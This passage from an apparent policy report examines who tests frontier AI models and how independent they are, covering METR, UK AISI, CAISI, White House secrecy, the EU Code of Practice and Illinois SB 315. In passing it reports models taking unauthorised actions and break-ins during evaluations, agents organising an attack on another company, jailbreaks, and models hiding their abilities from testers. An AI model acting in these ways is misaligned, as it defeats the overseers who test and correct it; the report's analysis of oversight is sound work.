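The memo's closest example is a black-box test of hacking misuse, in which testers see only the questions put to the model and its answers. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that public bodies fund several private evaluators to develop such tests, and perhaps also require AI companies to develop some that others can check. They recommend the same for studies of whether a model helps people make biological weapons using unclassified information. They recommend that governments develop the tests themselves when the subject is advanced biological weapons and testers need both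 classified information and deep access to the model.

Governments and private experts can also develop a test together, as UK AISI did with two security firms for its hacking challenges. This takes more work to organise, but the government can add classified information while the private experts supply skills the government lacks. Different groups can also develop and run a test, as NNSA and Anthropic did when they divided the work of testing the nuclear filter.

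### How independent is METR?

Anthropic says an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes closer to this standard than a firm that depends on fees from AI companies, because it takes no money from them and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It relies mainly on donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. UK AISI is also among its funders, so the British government already pays for part of this private alternative to its own testing.

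METR does accept free use of the companies' models, and describes this support as significant. In the Hugging Face investigation, it was worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. If a company withdrew it after a harsh report, METR would have to find the money elsewhere or do less work.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that independent evaluators need to be free to make and publish their own judgements, able to run and repeat their tests, and able to keep going over time. An evaluator might be free to publish whatever it likes but still depend on computing power that someone else can withdraw. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the resources were at most partly independent.

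Government institutes can have a similar problem, because being part of a government doesn't help much if another body controls the computers. Kenya's institute wrote tasks and translated test data for an international exercise in 2025, but there is no record of it running any models. Britain and Singapore led the exercise and the main testing.

Gyges makes a much harsher case against METR, starting with personal relationships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

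Gyges also points to $10 million that METR received from a programme at RAND, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, had paid for the programme. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along but admits there is no proof. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that anyone tried to influence METR's findings.

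The social ties are the more serious problem, because METR itself has confirmed them and people can go easy on their friends without meaning to. METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which is evidence that the ties haven't silenced it, but weaker evidence that it would say so if it thought a release should be stopped.

Gyges's other main complaint is that METR has no power. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR, which a bank can't do with its supervisors. This is a good objection to treating METR as a regulator, but it applies to UK AISI and CAISI too.

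Firms that charge AI companies for evaluations have a more obvious conflict of interest. A firm that needs repeat business has a reason to please its customers, and a company that dislikes one evaluator's findings can hire another next time. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and want to find ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

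Their proposed waiting periods would deal with another temptation. An evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic next year may not want to embarrass it now, and someone who has just left may be reluctant to criticise former colleagues' work. But few people have the skills for this work, and many of those who do learned them at AI companies, so a long waiting period would also make evaluators harder to hire.

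### Too few evaluators

The shortage of qualified evaluators is already affecting the tests. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR (2026) couldn't set an upper limit on the model's ability without developing more hard tasks. Partly because of information from Anthropic, it still thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

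METR depended even more on the company when it assessed Mythos 5.1 in September. It relied mainly on what it already knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It ran only a few tests of its own (METR, 2026). It had access to the model for ten business days, half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. An assessment like this can catch errors in the company's reasoning, but it is a poor substitute for a second set of tests.

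Private evaluators can cover several companies if the companies cooperate. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. Doing this continuously would take many more people, especially if every company wanted an embedded team.

Demand for private evaluators is growing. In September 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed an accord with the White House, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and it was in early talks with Hugging Face. New evaluators will need time to learn the work. A large consultancy can hire people quickly, but teaching them to recognise a model that is hiding its abilities takes longer.

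With few suppliers, one mistake can also affect many tests. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same evaluation partner. A country that relies on one government institute runs a similar risk.

Governments can ease the shortage by giving grants and computing power to new evaluators and by negotiating access for them. Thurnherr and colleagues see this partly as insurance for governments. If a public institute did all the testing and then lost its budget, nobody outside the companies would be ready to take over.

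## How independent are government evaluators?

UK AISI and CAISI charge no fees to the companies they test, so they avoid the most obvious conflict of interest that private evaluators face. But they rely on those companies for access to models, and on politicians for money, leaders and permission to publish. Removing only one of these dependencies would do little. A legal right to test every model, for example, would end any fear of losing access, but a minister could still suppress an institute's reports.

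### What the companies control

Under a voluntary system, a company rarely needs to refuse access outright, because it can just send the model late.

This makes an embarrassing report risky for the institute. If it expects to test ten more models from a company and thinks that publishing a harsh result has a 10% chance of ending its access, the expected loss is one model's worth of testing. That is about as valuable as the harsh result, so honest staff could decide to soften a few sentences.

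UK AISI doesn't seem to have softened its findings much. Its report on the July 2026 tests attributed 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5. A few weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first. It was later reported that Washington had asked companies not to share such models with Britain, which is a likelier explanation than punishment for the report, despite the timing.

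The American government has more leverage over companies because it can cancel contracts or restrict exports. Legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that the voluntary reviews created by President Trump's June executive order may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damaging its reputation and drawing closer national security scrutiny.

Companies also influence the rules. Lobbying reportedly cut the order's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

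### Hiring from the companies

Government evaluators hire from AI companies because few other people know how to do the work. Transformer reports that CAISI's head of AI safety in July 2026 was Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. Evaluators with this background may go easy on former colleagues, hope to return to the industry, or have absorbed the companies' ideas about which dangers matter.

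UK AISI's record is some evidence against the worry that evaluators hired from industry will go easy on AI companies. It has many former industry staff, and it found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested by the end of 2025. The worry that these evaluators share the companies' ideas about what to test is harder to check, because there is no record of tests that nobody thought of.

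In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run CAISI, then replaced him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns, partly because it disliked Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions.

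Removing Burns might have made CAISI more independent of AI companies if officials feared he would favour his old employer. If they were instead retaliating against Anthropic, it made CAISI less independent of the White House. Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been CAISI's acting director since.

### The White House takes control of CAISI's results

By May, the White House was deciding what CAISI could tell the public. Hadas Gold reported in *‘It feels like early COVID’* (CNN, August) that the White House had told CAISI to delete the notice about its May agreements because the notice would conflict with the planned executive order. CAISI was also told to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

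In June, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order. CAISI could continue testing models and working with other agencies, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston described the president's AI agenda as "a whole-of-government effort", which doesn't explain why CAISI had to pause its public reports.

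Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A short pause in publishing would have been reasonable while agencies worked out who was responsible for what, but in November the Associated Press was still reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

Republican Senator Ted Budd objected early on. In a letter of 30 June, included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's public reports on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

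Three weeks later, CAISI did publish an assessment of a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which it tested jointly with the UK's AISI (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models, unnamed in the study, averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

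The result may well be right, and the British institute's involvement makes it more believable. But if CAISI can publish when a Chinese model does badly and can't publish its findings on American ones, readers see a selected sample of its work. They can't tell whether officials would have allowed the report if Kimi K3 had won.

CAISI's work also had little influence inside the government. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the Commerce Department's export restrictions took the model offline in June, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what it could do. Transformer concludes that the restrictions came from a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders, and that CAISI's tests seem to have had little effect on the outcome. Transformer also suggests that a law defining CAISI's job would help protect it from politics.

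### A framework nobody could photograph

The June order directed officials to write a voluntary framework for reviewing models. On 3 August, the White House said they had finished it on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying the administration wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

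The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies. Industry had already sent back edits to a draft, but people at the meeting couldn't scan or photograph the final version, Axios reports. The White House declined to comment on its decision not to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The White House told the companies that it would hold a public event to promote the framework, Semafor reports, citing people familiar with the meeting.

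Governments often consult companies about rules that will affect them, but they usually let other people comment too, and then publish the rules. In this case, the companies under review could suggest changes, while most of their smaller competitors, independent researchers and the public couldn't read the result.

According to leaks, the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer doesn't release, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and a mix of administration officials, rather than a single agency, carries out the reviews, sources told Axios. The vague terms give officials enough discretion that they could decide one company's model needs a review and a friendlier company's similar model doesn't, and outsiders would struggle to prove this was unfair.

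Some officials and others in Washington defended the administration's approach as flexible, since fixed rules for AI could soon be out of date. That is a good reason for revising the rules often, but not for keeping them secret.

Secrecy may also discourage companies from volunteering for a review, because firms that officials hadn't briefed knew so little about it. Companies that release open models worried that customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

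Critics of the framework disagreed about how much regulation there should be. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which usually wants stricter oversight, worried that companies could build or test harmful capabilities without the public finding out, according to the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

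On 9 September, more than two dozen organisations from left and right, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, asked the White House to release the framework. They also wanted officials to inform Congress. They argued that secrecy could entrench the most powerful AI companies and would probably reduce public trust in the government (Ashley Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

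The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to enforce a freedom of information request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the reviews, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

On 30 October, the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises its reasons.

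| Records | Pages | Main reasons for withholding them |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of internal government discussions |
| A draft executive order from May | 7 | The privacy of internal discussions and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about which "trusted partners" could have early access | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential customer lists |

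The government has a reasonable case for withholding the messages, because they are based on companies' customer lists and hackers could use them to learn which organisations have a powerful new model. Its case for withholding the framework is weaker. The government said that releasing these records could cause "grave damage to national security", but in August an official had spoken as if the framework were unclassified. Officials had also let company staff read it. Officials may have classified the framework later, or it may contain a few sensitive passages, but the government said it couldn't safely release any part of the seven pages.

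### CAISI moves closer to the president

In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage CAISI six months earlier, so he may not have seen the move as a takeover.

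On 8 November, the Associated Press reported, citing two former government officials, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the version ABC News carried, critics feared that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry, while others thought CAISI might gain influence and money from being closer to the president.

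CAISI had a small budget and little influence over the decision to restrict Anthropic's models, so it could benefit from powerful allies. But Cairncross was one of the officials who had told it to stop publishing. An informal arrangement also makes responsibility harder to trace, so if a worrying finding disappears, Congress won't know whether to question the Commerce Department or the White House.

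There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISI finding. The known interference concerns who leads CAISI and what it can publish.

### Why didn't Britain get Mythos 5.1?

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times then reported that the company hadn't given UK AISI the model beforehand, though comparable American organisations had received access. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a company had kept a major model from UK AISI before launch.

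British officials worried that American AI companies were becoming protectionist and falling into line with the Trump administration. Anthropic gave no explanation, and the Cabinet Office said only that UK AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and other companies.

At the time, only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. But Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the same had been true of Mythos 5, which UK AISI was allowed to test. Anthropic may also have been worried about security. After Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in UK AISI's tests, the company paused some external hacking evaluations and tightened its controls. Security concerns would better justify delaying the hacking tests than withholding the model completely.

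On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with UK AISI before release, but had since reversed that decision. The White House and the two companies didn't immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The story gives no date or reason for the original request.

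If the Telegraph's report is right, the request is the simplest explanation for what happened to Mythos 5.1. It could also explain why OpenAI's September account of its jailbreak testing for GPT-6 Astra mentions no government team, though nobody has confirmed this. The request wasn't legally binding, but the administration that made it had forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June, so few companies would have wanted to refuse.

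UK AISI could still test the model after release, but its findings would come too late to improve the safeguards before launch. The British government also had no say in what the US government asked American companies to do.

Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that on 9 September Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed OpenAI's security incidents, evidently METR. An American nonprofit was therefore getting deeper access to Anthropic just as an allied government had lost early access to the company's newest model.

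### The NSA as examiner

The NSA helps write the classified hacking benchmark that its own director applies. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, argues that this leaves the most important judgements about AI inside an intelligence agency with a culture of secrecy. The executive order doesn't require unclassified summaries for Congress or give any role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

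The NSA writes the benchmark with the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency, so it doesn't have complete control. Many regulators also apply standards they helped write, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medicines. But a drug maker can read the FDA's criteria, comment on proposed rules and challenge a decision in court. An AI company that does badly on a secret test can't show that a competitor with the same score got better treatment.

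The NSA also spies on foreign governments, partly by hacking, and Axios reported in April that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. So it might want to keep access to a powerful hacking model that a purely defensive agency would want to restrict.

The NSA is also part of the Defense Department, whose secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. A federal court ruled against that designation in August. Nobody has shown that the NSA has treated Anthropic unfairly, but outsiders would find this very hard to check.

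Hadas Gold reports that some officials wanted the NSA to lead the testing, while others thought that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would get in the way.

### What needs to stay secret?

Hickok acknowledges that publishing the benchmark could help hostile governments work out which attacks the United States can detect. Companies could also train their models on the questions, and they may be more willing to tell testers about weaknesses if they know the details won't be published.

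Evaluators also have a reason to hide the pass mark. If companies knew that a score of 70 would trigger a review, they might keep a model's score at 69 until after its release, though they couldn't aim for 69 very accurately without knowing the questions.

A company could also work out a secret pass mark by submitting models repeatedly, so secrecy protects the mark less than it seems to. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, and the company has many versions of a model whose scores it can predict. It submits one that should score 50. If that version fails, it tries one that should score 75, and so on. Each result halves the range, so seven results would narrow it to less than one point (100/2⁷ ≈ 0.8). In practice, the company's predictions would be less exact, and officials have asked for models that are nearly ready for release, which limits how often it can try.

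Most of what outsiders need to judge a test is much less sensitive than the questions.

| Information | Main danger of publishing it | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries out reviews, how long they take and how to appeal | Very little | Before the first review |
| The model version, the testers' access and the hours they spent | Very little once the model is public | At release |
| Overall scores and margins of error | Shows criminals which models are best at hacking | Usually at release |
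| The pass mark | Companies may aim just below it | Before testing, if the questions are secret |
| A working jailbreak or software flaw | Others can copy it | After a fix, often without the full method |
| Test questions | Companies can train on them, and enemies can study them | After the test is retired, if at all |
| Nuclear secrets and intelligence on attackers | Could help build weapons or expose sources | Never, while they are classified |

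The Kimi K3 report shows that governments can publish hacking scores without revealing how to carry out an attack. UK AISI has done the same for American models many times. A company might reasonably object to scores for a model it hasn't announced, but that objection no longer applies once the model is on sale.

The government could at least prove that it hadn't changed the parts of a test that have to stay secret to suit a particular company. Before testing begins, it could put the questions, the scoring rules and the pass mark in a file, add a long random number, and publish the file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the file, and changing a single character produces a different code. An auditor with a security clearance could later recalculate the code and confirm that every company had faced the same test.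 The random number matters if the file is short, because otherwise outsiders could try every likely pass mark until the codes matched.

This wouldn't show that the test was any good. An auditor with a security clearance would still have to read the questions and check some of the marking, then publish a conclusion that the NSA couldn't edit.

### How much should people trust a government's result?

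Political pressure makes some results less believable than others. Suppose 20 out of 100 models have a serious flaw. An honest tester catches 16 of them and wrongly flags eight of the 80 sound models. If the tester publishes every result, 76 models get a clean report, and four of those, or about 5%, have the flaw.

Now suppose officials change half of the alarming reports into clean ones. There are now 88 clean reports, and 12 of them (about 14%) are for models that have the flaw. Clean reports have become much less reassuring, although the testers did the same work. Two-thirds of the remaining alarming reports are correct, the same share as before.

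A government warning deserves attention when it goes against the interests of the government's leaders. But officials may also want to exaggerate the danger of a company they dislike, which would make warnings about that company less reliable. In 2026, the American administration was reluctant to regulate AI and was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, so readers had reason to worry about pressure both to play down risks and to exaggerate them.

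For most American models, though, the public didn't get a CAISI report. The public learned what CAISI thought of Fable 5's safeguards only from Anthropic. CAISI was under instructions not to publish its reviews, so it couldn't easily correct a company that exaggerated its opinion. A company's account of a government tester's private conclusions is only slightly better evidence than the company's own claim.

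UK AISI's results deserve more trust because it publishes them under its own name, including some that embarrass companies and one report about its own failure to monitor its tests closely enough. But it isn't fully separate from politics, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Her role gives UK AISI influence but could make it harder to publish findings the prime minister would dislike.

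Joint tests like the one of Kimi K3 offer some protection, because anyone who wants to change the result has to convince two governments to accept the change. They work only if both governments have access to the model, and the US government was apparently able to keep new American models from British testers just by asking.

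## How should testing be divided between companies, governments and private evaluators?

British testers could lose early access to new American models because no law entitled them to it. Most frontier testing depends on voluntary offers of access, which a company or a government can withdraw. The EU, Illinois and the White House have each started to set out who should check what, and a bill in Congress would do the same. Their rules and proposals resemble four designs.

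| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who sees the results | Who can delay a release | How it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies test and a government spot-checks | Companies, plus taxpayers for the checks | The company | The company and the government | The company, or the government if the law allows | Nobody runs a test the company didn't think of |
| A government does only the work that needs secrets, and private evaluators do the rest | Taxpayers for the secret work, companies or donors for the rest | The company picks the private evaluators | The company, and each tester for its own part | Usually only the company | A danger falls between the two sets of testers |
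| Licensed private bodies verify companies under public supervision | Companies, through fees | The company from an approved list, or the supervisor | The company, the verifier and the supervisor | The supervisor, if a release requires a pass | Verifiers win business by being lenient |
| A government agency tests every frontier model | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | The law names the agency | The agency and the company | The agency, if the law allows | Models queue, or politicians interfere |

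### Europe lets the company go first

The EU comes closest to having companies test while a government spot-checks. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they obey the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Companies that sign the Code test their own models and report on the risks to the EU's AI Office. The Code's safety chapter, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, also requires them to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

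The Code lets a company skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. The second is when the company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. In the second case, the company has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

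Both exceptions are reasonable in principle. A slightly cheaper version of an earlier model doesn't need a month of outside testing. But the company judges how similar the two models are, largely from its own tests, which an outside evaluator was supposed to check. The exception for companies that search for an evaluator and fail to find one will apply most often when evaluators are scarce, as they were in 2026, and a company that offers poor terms will have even more trouble finding one.

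The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict or withdraw the model. UK AISI and CAISI have none of these powers. However, companies don't need the Commission's approval to launch a model, so the Commission would usually be acting against one already in use.

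Spot checks also can't catch a danger the company never tested for, and OpenAI had no test for whether its agents would organise an attack on another company.

### Auditors by New Year's Eve

The American arrangement is closer to the design in which the government does only the classified testing. National security agencies run the classified hacking benchmark, and under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, private auditors are supposed to check most of the rest. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

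Each company promised four layers of control, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The company will monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. An internal team and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" will each check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent directors will receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

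The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company should form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold the board committee's meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that none of these dates requires the auditors to finish anything. A company could meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract on 31 December.

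Oddly, companies have to hire auditors a month before they need to have any standards for the auditors to apply, and the companies write those standards themselves. Under the accord, auditors check whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a company intends its filter to block only crude requests for weapons advice, and the filter does so, the auditor can truthfully approve it even if a patient chemist would get past it in an afternoon.

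The December statement describes a wider job. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes it as asking companies to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor with that job could say that the filter was too weak, so it matters which wording ends up in the contracts. Anthropic can't "hire" METR in the ordinary sense, because METR takes no money from AI companies. But the accord itself only asks companies to "partner" with an evaluator, and METR's team at Anthropic would presumably count.

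The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Under the text, it may make sense to turn the four layers into law later. For now, a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and the White House's anger, which in 2026 was a more serious threat than it may sound. Microsoft, which agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, is not among the six signatories.

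The auditor's findings go to the company's own directors. The accord has no provision for publishing the findings or sending them to a government, so the board can go ahead with a launch even if the auditor warns that it is reckless.

### Who audits the auditors?

A licensing system would give the government some control over who the private testers are. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would have private bodies called independent verification organisations check AI companies within a civilian-run federal system. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argued that AI oversight belongs where people can see and question it, "not buried inside the national security apparatus", as Nolan reported in August 2026, when the bill was new. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

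Computer security already has a licensing system of this kind. Under Common Criteria, the maker of a product such as a firewall pays an approved private laboratory to test it. A national authority supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate. In the United States, NIST accredits the laboratories and the NSA runs the programme that oversees them. Two of the bodies now involved in AI testing therefore have long experience of supervising private testers. The main drawback is that a certificate covers only one version of a product, and the maker may have changed the product by the time the certificate arrives.

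The design depends heavily on who picks the verifier. Suppose there are five licensed verifiers, and each has a 10% chance of passing a company that ought to fail. If the supervisor assigns one at random, the company has a 10% chance of passing. If the company can quietly try all five and keep the best result, and the verifiers' mistakes are independent, its chance rises to about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). The supervisor can prevent this without much money or any new science, either by choosing the verifier or by making companies disclose every verification they started and abandoned.

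Illinois has gone further than Congress, though it does not require licences. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI companies. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the annual audits begin in January 2028. They will cover companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

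Under Illinois SB 315, the company chooses its auditor. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and be free of certain conflicts of interest, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Daniel Didech, a state legislator, expected small specialist firms and the big international accounting firms to do the audits, as *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported. Concerns from Anthropic and others led to amendments on auditors' qualifications and trade-secret protection.

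These auditors will mostly check compliance. They have to report whether the company has substantially obeyed the law, explain each way it hasn't, and assess its internal controls. The law requires the company to write a safety framework and follow it, so a company that follows an unambitious framework could get a clean audit even if its model is dangerous. The law limits this a little by requiring the framework to set thresholds for catastrophic risk and describe how the company uses outside evaluators.

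An annual audit could also miss a model's entire useful life. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 within five months in 2026. The threshold of 10²⁶ calculations could also exclude very capable models if companies learn to train more efficiently.

The law's most useful provision may be a lesser-known one that requires large developers to send a state agency summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. These summaries would cover models that a company never plans to release, like the main one behind the Hugging Face attack. The law also makes it easier to arrange outside testing early, because giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it under the text from the Illinois General Assembly.

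Illinois can't block a release because of a bad audit. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for an initial violation and $3 million for each later one. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that only just falls under the law, and 0.03% for one with $10 billion in revenue. Bad publicity would probably hurt a company more than the fine. The state can also charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law, which addresses the complaint that taxpayers pay for AI companies' safety checks.

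### What would it take for a government to test everything?

No government tests every frontier model. The closest attempt is a voluntary US framework from August 2026, under which a developer gives the government a nearly finished model for up to 30 days. Nolan reports that the government would hold the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it, and limit access for the developer's own employees.

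Unlike the other designs, the last condition would limit accidents inside the company during testing, because staff couldn't use the new model for 30 days. It would also slow the company's work, since AI companies use their newest models to build the next ones. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to submit a model late, submit a weaker version, or withdraw on the grounds that participation is voluntary.

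The framework apparently covers only closed models, so it leaves out the open Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot that worry the American government most. An American agency could hardly make a Chinese company hand over a model before release, so "every frontier model" would in practice mean every American one. The agency could still download the open Chinese models on the day they came out, and the British and American institutes' joint test of Kimi K3 suggests that testing them after release works reasonably well.

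The design would work only if a legislature gave the agency a legal right of access to each model, enough staff to avoid queues, and a rule for what happens after a bad result. The legislature would also have to arrange for someone to check the agency, as the Federation of American Scientists has proposed for the NSA's classified hacking test.

The Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. Universities and nonprofits run these centres for the government under long-term agreements. The Federation suggests MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, all of which have worked on AI and cybersecurity. The centres would do the assessment, and officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The government already buys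 cloud computing in a similar way, with outside assessors examining a service's security before an agency authorises it.

The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers this "manageable" because the centres already have defence contracts, technical staff and secure buildings. The cost would depend mostly on the number of experts needed. Fifteen people at $400,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost $6 million a year, which is very little for the Pentagon but more than half of CAISI's annual budget. Time would be harder to find, because if a centre used ten of the 30 days, the NSA would have 20 left.

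AI companies don't fund these centres, and the centres' agreements restrict outside work, so the centres have no stake in whether a particular model passes. Their independence from the NSA is much more doubtful. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors all four, and the NSA itself sponsors the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. If that centre checked the NSA's benchmark, it would be reviewing its own sponsor's work. The Energy Department's laboratories would be a better choice, since they answer to a different cabinet secretary and ten national laboratories already take part in the TRAINS Taskforce.

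The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models. This would be inexpensive and seems harmless. A hospital or a water company could find out whether it qualified, and the criteria would reveal nothing about the hacking test.

### How much of a review should be public?

In all four designs, one party writes a report and another would prefer to limit who reads it. Anthropic, for example, cut material from METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic's research. People who favour outside reviews disagree about whether such cuts are acceptable. Brundage and colleagues would accept publication of only the conclusions, while Cotra wants the evidence published wherever possible.

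Charnock and colleagues set out four options for what evaluators who work inside a company could publish: nothing, only an announcement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. They recommend the detailed report, with limits on redaction similar to those METR's team has agreed with Anthropic. The company would then state publicly which recommendations it planned to follow.

The accord includes none of this. Illinois requires a company to publish a summary and a redacted copy of its audit within 30 days of receiving it. The company must also send the report to the state agency and the attorney general, but lawyers describe this duty differently. Levi and colleagues write that the company sends them the redacted copy, while Cooley writes that it sends "the audit report". If officials get only the redacted version, they will have to trust the company about what it cut.

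Lawyers also have reasons to want less written down. Cooley warns that an audit report could guide regulators and serve as evidence in lawsuits, and suggests that companies review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. That is good advice for companies, but auditors have less to examine when companies write less down. A legislature could reduce this problem by protecting companies that report a flaw and fix it promptly, but not those that hide one.

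Whatever else a company removes from the public version, readers should be able to see what the evaluators asked for and didn't get, and whether they disagreed with the company about the risk.

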